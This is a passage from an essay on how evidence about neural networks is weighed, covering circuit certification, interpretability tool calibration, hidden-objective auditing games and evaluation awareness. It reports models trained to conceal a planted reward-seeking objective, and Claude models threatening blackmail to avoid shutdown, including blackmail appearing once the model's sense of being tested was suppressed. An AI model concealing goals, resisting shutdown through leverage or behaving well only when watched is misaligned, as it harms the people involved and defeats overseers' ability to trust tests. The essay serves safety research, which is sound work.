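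The second part holds because the likelihood ratio against a true alternative averages 1 at every stage, so the ratio has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20. Investigators who wait for a ratio of 20 will wrongly reject that alternative at most 5 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so if each trial adds D* to the logarithm of the ratio on average, they will need about 3/D* trials. He and colleagues also prove that investigators can get close to the minimum without knowing the mechanism beforehand, at least when α is very small.

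### The twin networks

D* is exactly zero for the two networks described earlier, one with loops and one without, if experimenters only set the input and read the output after two updates. In the network with loops, each of the four units computes whether an odd number of the other three are on. By the second update, the input has reached the output by three routes, and the starting value of every other unit has reached it by two. Values that arrive twice cancel out, so only the input and some noise remain. The other network passes the input along a chain, with the noise adjusted to match. In both networks, the output equals the input 57.8 per cent of the time.

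The experimenters could tell the networks apart by comparing their outputs after one update or three. But He and colleagues prove that for any network with loops and any chosen delay, there is a loop-free network with the same inputs and outputs at that delay. The loop-free network may need many more units, much as Block's conversation machine needed an enormous list. A value of zero therefore applies only to a particular claim tested by a particular experiment, and a different experiment might still provide evidence about the claim.

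### Certifying the size of a circuit

He and colleagues define the size of a circuit by patching. They replace the activations of a set of units with those from another input, and measure how often the network then gives the answer that the other input calls for. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set for which this happens more often than a threshold, usually 90 per cent. By this measure, the thirty networks with perfect accuracy had circuits of two, three or four units.

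For a claim that some small set of heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, D* depends on how far the best set is above the threshold. If the best set succeeds 95 per cent of the time, each success favours the claim over a rate of exactly 90 per cent by 0.95/0.90, and each failure cuts the ratio in half. The logarithm rises by 0.0167 per trial on average, so investigators need at least 179 trials at α = 0.05. The cost increases steeply as the rate gets closer to the threshold:

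| Success rate of the best set | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 179 |
| 0.91 | 5,200 |
| 0.905 | 21,000 |

When the success rate is half as far from the threshold, the number of interventions needed roughly quadruples. In GPT-2 small, the best set of three heads succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, and the certificate typically required about 94,000 interventions. In a model with the same design but different random choices in training, a pair of heads succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time, and 391 interventions were enough.

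Trying each set of heads on a batch of sentences and reading off the result saves effort, but it can lead to false claims, because the more sets are tried, the more likely one is to pass the threshold by chance. He and colleagues tested this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It led to asserting the false claim 38 per cent of the time with 100 sentences and 16 per cent with 2,000.

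The largest experiment covered seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the name task, recalling the capitals of countries and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, the researchers searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot study. Before the main test, they recorded each claim and predicted a range for the number of interventions needed to certify it. They then certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the certified claims. Each certified set also passed the threshold on a separate sample of sentences. The other three claims may still be true, since failing to certify a claim does not refute it.

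Each of these claims was that some set of heads, up to a given size, was enough. The researchers also certified 118 claims that no single head, or no pair of heads, was enough. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. The researchers established the exact circuit size for six of the sixteen combinations of model and task. In one family of models that recalled capitals almost perfectly, the circuit had exactly two heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters but three in both a smaller and a larger model.

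They used the same method on refusals of harmful requests. In five models, with at most 200 trials each, they certified that removing a single direction from the activations (a particular combination of the numbers in the list) would stop the model's refusals for more than 90 per cent of such requests. The models refused 65 to 91 per cent of harmful requests before the change and at most 1.4 per cent afterwards.

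### What the certificates leave open

These certificates protect very well against being misled by chance, but the investigators still have to choose which components to test, which sentences to use and what to call the information they find.

To measure circuits in language models, He and colleagues changed only attention heads, and only at the last word. In GPT-2 small, the smallest successful set was heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, three of Wang and colleagues' four S-inhibition heads. This set includes none of the name movers, and it could not include the heads that detect the repetition, because those work earlier in the sentence. A circuit size of three therefore means that changing three heads is usually enough to change the answer while the rest of the network continues to work, not that only three heads take part.

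The number of heads needed also depends on the threshold. At 95 per cent instead of 90, GPT-2 small needs four of the fourteen heads the researchers considered. In another model, the number needed at 95 per cent rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task stayed above 97 per cent.

For GPT-2 small, the sentences came from 12 templates and 149 names, and the guarantee applies only to sentences drawn in the same way. Some findings hold up better than others when the wording changes. When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the score for patching head 9.9 hardly changed, going from 1.02 to 0.96. The features that responded to particular names still did so, but they affected the output much less.

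It is also unclear what information the three heads carry. When John gives the drink instead of Mary, both the repeated name and the place where it first appeared change. The heads might be passing on either "avoid John" or "avoid the second name", and a certificate based on such pairs of sentences cannot show which. Wang and colleagues changed one while keeping the other fixed, and found that both mattered, but position mattered more. *MIB* (2025), a set of tests for interpretability methods, describes a formula for predicting the model's preference between the names that gives position a weight of 2.31 and the name itself 0.99. Describing the information as "the repeated name" would therefore leave out most of what these heads do.

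### Internal evidence as a joint test

A hypothesis about what a part of a network does predicts the result of a patch or an ablation only together with several auxiliary assumptions:

- The investigators are examining the right parts, at the right places in the input.
- The intervention changes what they meant to change and nothing else that matters.
- The rest of the network does not compensate.
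- The score they use reflects the behaviour they are interested in.
- The inputs are representative of the ones the claim is about.
- The name they give to a feature or a variable is correct.

Duhem's problem returns when an experiment fails. Removing the "cryptographic keys" feature did not improve GPT-2's answers, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped the hypothesis that this feature caused the mistakes. They were right to stop relying on the hypothesis, but the experiment does not completely refute it. At least nine other features were almost as strongly associated with failure, and any one of them alone might have kept causing the mistakes after the first was removed. Removing all ten together would test this.

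The scoring method may also be at fault. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as wrong unless the next word was the right name, and by this standard GPT-2 got 79.7 per cent right. Wang and colleagues' 99.3 per cent came from comparing only the two names. If GPT-2 had continued "gave the keys to" with "the manager", the stricter score would have counted it as a failure, even if it gave Mary a higher probability than John. GPT-2's errors in the sentences about keys might therefore have little to do with confusing the names. Comparing the two names' probabilities in those 45 sentences would show whether it confused them.

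Successful experiments depend on assumptions too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction in the activations can produce the expected change in output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose one number in a network is 1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but nothing later in the network reads it. A second number is always 0, but would change the output if it were not. An investigator takes the direction that combines the two numbers equally and patches its value from a Mary sentence into a John sentence. This changes the first number from −1 to 0 and the second from 0 to 1. The second number then changes the output, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the network normally uses this direction to carry the answer.

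Makelov and colleagues ask for additional evidence that the network really uses the direction, but they do not reject such experiments. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) defends the method and uses it to look for a variable in GPT-2 that records whether the repeated name came first. Toy cases like the one above show that the mistake is possible, but they don't measure how often people make it. An investigator could discover the mistake in that case by patching each number separately, since neither patch would change the output.

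Someone with a network's weights can test many of these assumptions with further experiments. They can widen the search for components, try several kinds of ablation, or check their tools on networks whose mechanisms they already know. It is harder to tell from a network's internals whether the test conditions are representative of ordinary use. If a model detects that it is being tested, its activations may differ from those in ordinary use, and a circuit that investigators find in them may not be the one the model ordinarily relies on.

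## How the tools for looking inside are themselves tested

Anything interpretability researchers learn from a probe or a sparse autoencoder depends on the auxiliary assumption that the tool works. Galileo could test that assumption about his telescope by pointing it at things he could also see up close. Researchers studying a network usually have to test their tools without knowing the right answer, because they rarely have another way to find out what the network's activations mean.

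### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that experimenters in general are in this position. According to Franklin's *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), Collins thought that a correct outcome is one that comes from good apparatus, and that good apparatus is apparatus that gives the correct outcome. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

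Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity predicts. In 1969, the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium cylinders. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To know whether their detectors were good enough, they needed to know whether there were any waves to detect, which was what they had built the detectors to find out. In *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Perovic (2017) explains that Collins did not think calibration alone could break this circle, and believed that scientists escape it through an agreement that comes from outside the experiment.

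Franklin thinks calibration is a good reason to trust an instrument. His example in *Experiment in Physics* (1998) is a new spectrometer, which splits light into its wavelengths. Hydrogen gives off light at well-known wavelengths called the Balmer series. If the spectrometer shows these correctly, physicists have more reason to believe what it shows about an unfamiliar substance, and if it doesn't, they have good reason to doubt it. They can also check that an instrument shows errors they know should be there. Chemists sometimes had to mix a substance with oil before measuring its infrared spectrum, so a working instrument should also have shown the oil's spectrum. Franklin doesn't claim that such checks guarantee a correct result.

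Calibration also assumes that the known cases resemble the unknown ones. Weber's critics sent pulses of energy into their detectors and found that his way of analysing the data was worse than theirs at picking out the pulses. Weber accepted this but replied that real gravitational waves might not be like the pulses. His critics then tried his method on their own data and still found no waves, which tested his objection without requiring them to agree on what a gravitational wave would look like.

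The philosopher Hasok Chang describes a slower way out of the circle in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, we would need to measure the true temperature with a thermometer we already trusted. People began with their own sense of hot and cold, which was enough to show that the liquid in a tube rises as it warms. They then used the tube to correct their senses, finding, for example, that a cellar that feels warm in winter and cool in summer hardly changes temperature. Fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, later gave them a numerical scale.

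In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same kind with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air, though this did not prove that they were right. Physicists later used a better theory of heat to correct the air thermometer. Each stage relied on an imperfect standard that the next stage improved, a process Chang calls epistemic iteration.

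### A chip that engineers already understand

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games for an early Atari console, which used an almost identical chip. Engineers know how the chip works at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two numbers), and stores the result.

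Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording tried this method on the chip, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

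The experiment's results were correct, but it would have been wrong to conclude from them that the transistors were specific to one game. The transistors perform simple operations that many programs use, and one game happened to need some operations that another did not. Someone could make the same mistake by switching off an attention head in a language model and naming it after the task that fails.

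An algorithm that analysed the chip's wiring sorted transistors into types by their connections. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, but some of the groups did correspond to real functions, such as storing digital values. Jonas and Kording also analysed the transistors' activity in several ways. They concluded that all these methods revealed interesting structure but did not give anything close to an engineering student's understanding of processors.

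Jonas and Kording suggested that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Work on GPT-2's name task roughly follows this advice, since it uses thousands of sentences that differ only in chosen ways. A method could also fail on a chip and work on a network, or the reverse. The chip has far less redundancy than a brain, so it would not have revealed that other components can compensate for a missing one. But Jonas and Kording point out that the chip should in many ways have been the easier case, because it is small, it behaves the same way every time, and they could record everything in it.

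### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the scan into 8,064 small volumes and looked for activity in each. Sixteen seemed to respond to the photographs. When the researchers corrected for the number of volumes they had tested, none did.

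Joshi and colleagues cite this study because interpretability researchers also search through huge numbers of possible explanations. The equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any learned concepts a method finds in it are false positives.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer, until it could no longer recognise anything. Some methods then produced very different maps, as they should. Others, including a popular one called guided backpropagation, still outlined the object in the picture, which looked like a good explanation because the outlines were already in the image.

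Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. To handle thousands of features, researchers often show a language model texts that activate each feature and have it describe the feature. They then score the description by how well it predicts which new texts will activate the feature. Joshi and colleagues note that these scores can be high even for random structure, citing a 2025 study by Thomas Heap and colleagues. Heap's team trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained transformers.

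A description of a feature can score well even in a random network. Such a network still turns different words into different activations, so it can easily have a feature that responds only to the word "keys". The description "the word keys" would then be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned. Suppose 80 per cent of descriptions score well in a trained network and 70 per cent in a random one. A high score is then only 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.1, times as likely in the trained network, so it is weak evidence that a feature reflects something learned.

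Tests that depend on a network's ability to do a task are less vulnerable. A random network cannot complete the sentence about Mary and John, so patching some of its heads will not reliably switch its answer from one name to the other.

A method that finds nothing in a random network may still be useless, because a method that can't detect anything would also find nothing there. To find out whether a method can detect something, researchers need to test it on a network that they know contains it.

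### A model with a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues made such a network for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a version of Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. The planted property was a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. Researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 mistaken preferences of reward models, including one for recipes that contain chocolate and one against advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

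The researchers left out the other five preferences as a check. The model acted on preferences that had appeared only in the documents, which was evidence that training had produced a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, using conversations with the model, sparse autoencoders and searches of its training data. The fourth team failed; it could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data. The game showed that people with access to both can find a hidden objective, at least this one. It showed less about how well any particular tool works, because the successful teams had several and the training data included documents that came close to stating the objective.

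Trenton Bricken and colleagues later had an AI agent play the game. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The sparse autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. It would be much less useful if an objective had arisen without any document describing it.

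### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, on the same model. It consists of two language models. The first receives a list of activations from one position in a text and describes them in a few short paragraphs. The second receives only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that a description must contain a lot of information about the activations if the second model can rebuild them from it.

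The researchers measure the accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Always guessing the average activations would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after preliminary training on summaries of texts, and between 0.6 and 0.8 at the end of training.

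A good score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the preliminary training, the text sometimes turned into gibberish even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers checked whether the finished descriptions used a private code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the accuracy only slightly, so most of the information seemed to be in their ordinary meaning.

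The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something that affected the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The autoencoder's description of the model's activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse and cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

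The edit might have made the word "mouse" more probable and had nothing to do with a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without mentioning any number for the model to give, and the model then chose odd numbers more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

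In the auditing game, the investigator was another AI model, chosen partly because it did not know about the original game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the investigator found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had the autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent of attempts, even with other interpretability tools. The researchers had not trained the autoencoder on the invented documents, but they had started from a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on them. They think the autoencoder brought out what that copy had learned.

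This is a clear improvement, but an audit that finds nothing is still very weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. If an investigator misses a hidden objective 87 per cent of the time and never reports one that isn't there, finding nothing favours the absence of an objective by 1 / 0.87, or 1.15 to 1. Twenty independent attempts that all found nothing would raise this to about 16 to 1, but attempts with the same tool on the same model are not independent, because if the tool cannot detect an objective, every attempt will miss it.

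A report of a hidden objective could be much stronger evidence, depending on how often investigators report one in a model that has none. If they do so 1 per cent of the time, a report favours a real objective by about 13 to 1. If they do so 10 per cent of the time, it favours one by only 1.3 to 1. Researchers cannot measure this rate by repeating the game on a model that they know has a hidden objective.

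They also had evidence that investigators in a real audit would lack about which layer to choose. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model mistakes. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often revealed particular habits, such as a preference for chocolate, but not the objective behind them.

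### Known errors

Natural language autoencoders often invent details. In the couplet experiment, a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text given to the model. Another description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such mistakes were usually related to the real subject, and that broad claims were more reliable than specific ones. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring positions in the text. More training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims.

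Mistakes about the text are easy to catch by reading it, but claims about the model's reasoning, such as that it suspected a trick, are much harder to check. The tool is a language model, so it might be generating what a model would probably think in that situation instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers who apply the same rules of thumb to both kinds of claim assume that the tool makes similar mistakes about both.

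Researchers can still check whether the tool's results change when they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's awareness that it is being tested. The tool detected more awareness in tests than in ordinary use. On a well-known set of programming problems, it indicated awareness 26 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website. It also detected more when the researchers directly strengthened the model's internal signals of being tested, and less when they weakened them. Making test questions more realistic generally reduced the amount detected or left it about the same.

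These figures are not estimates of how often the model recognised a test. The researchers examined 50 positions in each response and counted the whole response as aware if the description of any one position suggested awareness. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, they detected less awareness this way than the model openly expressed. Like the early tubes of liquid that preceded the thermometer, the tool can at present show that there is more awareness in one case than in another, but it has no reliable scale.

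### From planted properties to natural ones

Weber's reply to his critics applies to all planted properties. Investigators who can find an objective that someone trained into a model might not find one that arose by itself. To infer the second ability from the first, they need the further auxiliary assumption that the two kinds of objective are about equally easy to detect.

The hidden objective in the auditing game may have been unusually easy to put into words because the invented documents had already described it, whereas a natural objective might have no name. When the investigating model succeeded, it had typically found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases" or something similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a related worry about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. A model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the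 trigger, even though other methods can detect it, so a tool that works by producing descriptions could miss it.

Planting a property can also leave traces that natural properties lack. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours by comparing a model's individual units before and after the training that produced those behaviours. This works well when someone has added one behaviour to a finished model. If an objective develops gradually while the model learns everything else, there may be no earlier version that differs mainly in lacking that objective.

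The assumption can matter more than the quality of the tool. Suppose a tool detects planted objectives 90 per cent of the time. If natural ones are equally easy to detect, finding nothing favours their absence by 10 to 1. Now suppose investigators think there is only a 0.5 chance that natural objectives are so easy to detect, and that otherwise the tool would detect them 10 per cent of the time:

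| Detection rate for planted objectives | Confidence that it carries over | Finding nothing favours absence by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 5.6 |

Making the tool almost perfect on planted objectives barely helps. Evidence that its success carries over to natural ones helps a great deal.

The best evidence of this kind comes from natural faults whose causes researchers later confirmed by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but it still did so when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The autoencoder's descriptions had referred to Russian before the message mentioned vodka. Five conversations, each with a different language, showed the same pattern, and the descriptions rarely referred to any other foreign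 language.

This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong confirmation because the search could easily have found nothing, and the examples were in the data whether or not the tool worked. They also report that the model kept giving a wrong answer to a mathematics problem after calculating the right one, and that they used the tool to trace this fault to the training data too.

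Two successes show that the tool can help with natural faults, but they don't give a success rate. Both faults were visible in the model's behaviour, so the researchers knew there was something to explain. Explaining a visible fault is easier than finding an objective that never shows in a model's behaviour. A collection of natural faults, including ones on which the tools failed, would be a much better test. Researchers could also use what they learn from natural faults to plant more realistic ones, much as people used each generation of thermometers to help make the next.

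### How far researchers trust the tools

Hopes for a complete explanation of large networks have fallen since 2023, when sparse autoencoders first seemed to break activations into understandable concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes what went wrong. Different teams studying the same model found different sets of features. A feature that seemed to stand for God might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally worked no better than simpler methods.

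In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to work out everything a network does, and would concentrate on particular safety problems and measure its progress by experiment. This makes the tools easier to test, because a team can check whether a monitor catches more bad behaviour than a simpler method does, even if nobody knows whether the team's account of the network is correct.

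Some researchers have become more optimistic since then. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that about 90 per cent of the units in one open language model have a single main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reports that several people at OpenAI called this a historic breakthrough, while interpretability specialists were more restrained. thezvi thinks it is important progress but does not expect it to solve interpretability soon. Jonas and Kording's work on the microprocessor supports this doubt, because their methods did not reveal how the chip worked even though every transistor has a simple job that they knew in advance.

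Anthropic's position has changed too. In 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recent advances had raised the possibility of understanding AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the company's interpretability team was now giving priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining networks had proved difficult, while turning their activations into text was going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

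One reason to use these tools anyway is that the alternative, reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, may be getting worse. Developers have relied heavily on this written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. A monitor that reads only the text could therefore miss more of the important reasoning.

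## What the two kinds of evidence confirm together

A tool for looking inside a model can be useful even if nobody would rely on it alone, because it can check an auxiliary assumption behind a behavioural test. The representativeness assumption is a good candidate, because testers who see only a model's answers often cannot tell whether it would have behaved as well if it had not recognised the test.

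### The blackmail test

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude plays a company's email assistant. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to expose the affair, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never does, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*.

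In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of the 180 runs. If the runs were representative of real use, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that the blackmail rate was below about 1.7 per cent. But in 71 per cent of the runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test.

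To find out whether this mattered, the researchers used a tool they had devised, the Jacobian lens. Suppose someone slightly changes one of the numbers that a middle layer has computed. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's numbers, from which the model works out how probable each next word is. A Jacobian is a table of how much each of the last layer's numbers changes for a small change in each of the middle layer's. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 texts, and included the effects on later positions in each text:

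J = average of (change in h_final at position t′) / (change in h at position t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h is the middle layer's list of numbers and h_final is the last layer's. To read a particular list, the researchers multiply it by J and then apply the model's own final step, which rescales the result (norm) and uses a stored table W to score every word:

word scores = W · norm(J h)

The highest-scoring words are those that such activations tend to make the model produce eventually, even if it doesn't produce them this time. Each word also has its own direction in the activations, which researchers can strengthen or remove.

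Barez and colleagues point out that the lens can identify only concepts that have a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and that its results are hard to interpret in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues report that they sometimes could not make sense of the top words even in the middle layers.

In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "leverage" as Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the emails, before the model had written anything. The researchers then suppressed the directions for 28 words and fragments of this kind, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", throughout the middle layers and at every position in the text. They ran the test another 180 times:

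| | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Model states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If suppression had no effect, the probability that all 13 attempts would fall in the suppressed runs would be about one in 10,000.

### What the suppression changed

The researchers concluded that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour. There are other possible explanations, and a different control would test each of them:

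| Why suppression led to blackmail | Control | Result if this is the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer recognised the test | Make the scenario more realistic and leave the activations alone | Blackmail appears |
| Any interference of this size does damage | Suppress 28 unrelated words equally strongly | Blackmail appears about as often |
| The model could no longer write that it was in a test | Block the words in its output only | Blackmail appears about as often |
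| The labels are wrong, and the directions also stand for dishonesty | Suppress words such as "fraud" and "trick" instead | Blackmail appears about as often |

Suppression is unlikely to have severely damaged the model, because in most of the suppressed runs it still declined and gave coherent reasons, for example that blackmail is wrong regardless of its own situation. Subtler damage is harder to rule out, because the study compared only runs with and without suppression.

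Gurnee and colleagues controlled better for damage in another experiment. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when asked, and it became more honest even when nobody asked for reflections. In a test of whether it would admit that a software bug had been made up, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so the suppression did not make every model less honest. In a second test, a similar suppression raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the effect in that test did not depend on the training.

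Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team and reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation, offers the third explanation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he argues that suppression may simply stop the model from writing certain words. Because what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next, this could change its behaviour even if it still recognised the test.

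Nanda nevertheless expects part of the effect to be real, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it did not mention a test. If blackmail had been as common in those runs as in the suppressed runs, we would expect about four attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 per cent. This comparison is weaker than a proper control, since the runs where the model did not mention a test may have differed from the others in other ways too.

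The labels are also ambiguous. A model could represent "fake" because the situation is staged, because a statement is false or because someone is being dishonest. The lens showed "fake" when Claude Opus 4.6 was itself being dishonest, deciding to insert an invented bug into some code. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), words related to falsity appeared in the lens when a model read a statement it treated as false. If suppressing "fake" also weakened Sonnet 4.5's representation of dishonesty, the model might have become more willing to blackmail someone even if it still suspected it was being tested.

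*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) notes that the directions for different words may overlap. Suppressing one word can therefore affect others. Suppose the direction for "fake" is (1, 0) and the direction for "fraud" is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the "fake" part from an activation of (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0.8), which reduces the strength of "fraud" from 1 to 0.64.

Some evidence supports the researchers' interpretation of the labels. They found a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to both hoax science papers and the blackmail emails. The lens labels it "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When they suppressed the feature, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. They also built a score from two words, "fictional" and "simulation", and tried it on Opus 4.6. Rewriting tests to look more like real use lowered the average score in all eleven sets they tried,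 and the drop was statistically significant in eight.

The suppression may also have left some of the model's recognition of tests in place. Nanda expects such interventions to remove only part of a concept. In *No Space Like J-Space*, thezvi suspects that the model also has a more automatic awareness of tests that the lens does not capture. A reply to the LessWrong copy of the essay suggests that this automatic awareness would be shallower, so a realistic scenario could fool it.

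It is fairly probable that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the test. This was probably not the only reason, since the model did not attempt blackmail in 167 of the 180 suppressed runs. The original result is still good evidence about scenarios the model recognises as staged, but it is much weaker evidence about situations the model would take to be real. The 7 per cent blackmail rate in the suppressed runs does not estimate the rate in those situations either, because nobody uses a model with these directions suppressed.

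Other models may react differently. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that strengthening and weakening test awareness in several models with public weights changed how they behaved on safety-related tasks, but the effect varied from model to model.

### Adding a readout to the safety test

The earlier safety test example can show how much such a check helps. When the testers were 50 per cent confident that the test was representative, a pass raised the probability of H, the hypothesis that the model has no harmful disposition, from 0.5 to 0.63. Suppose they now have a readout that flags test recognition in 80 per cent of unrepresentative runs and 10 per cent of representative ones.

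If there is no flag, their confidence that the test was representative rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

A harmful model would then pass with a probability of 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.95 × 0.18, or about 0.34, and a pass raises the probability of H to 0.75. The same steps give the result for a flag:

| | Confidence that the test was representative | Chance that a harmful model passes | Probability of H after a pass |
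|---|---|---|---|
| No readout | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Readout, no flag | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Readout, flag | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

A flag makes the pass almost worthless as evidence, but it does not show that the model is harmful. If the readout raises no flag, one pass is about as strong evidence as two passes on independent tests without a readout. Even a perfect readout could raise the probability of H only to 0.83 after a single pass, because a harmful model passes a representative test one time in five. The testers would need more tests to raise it further.

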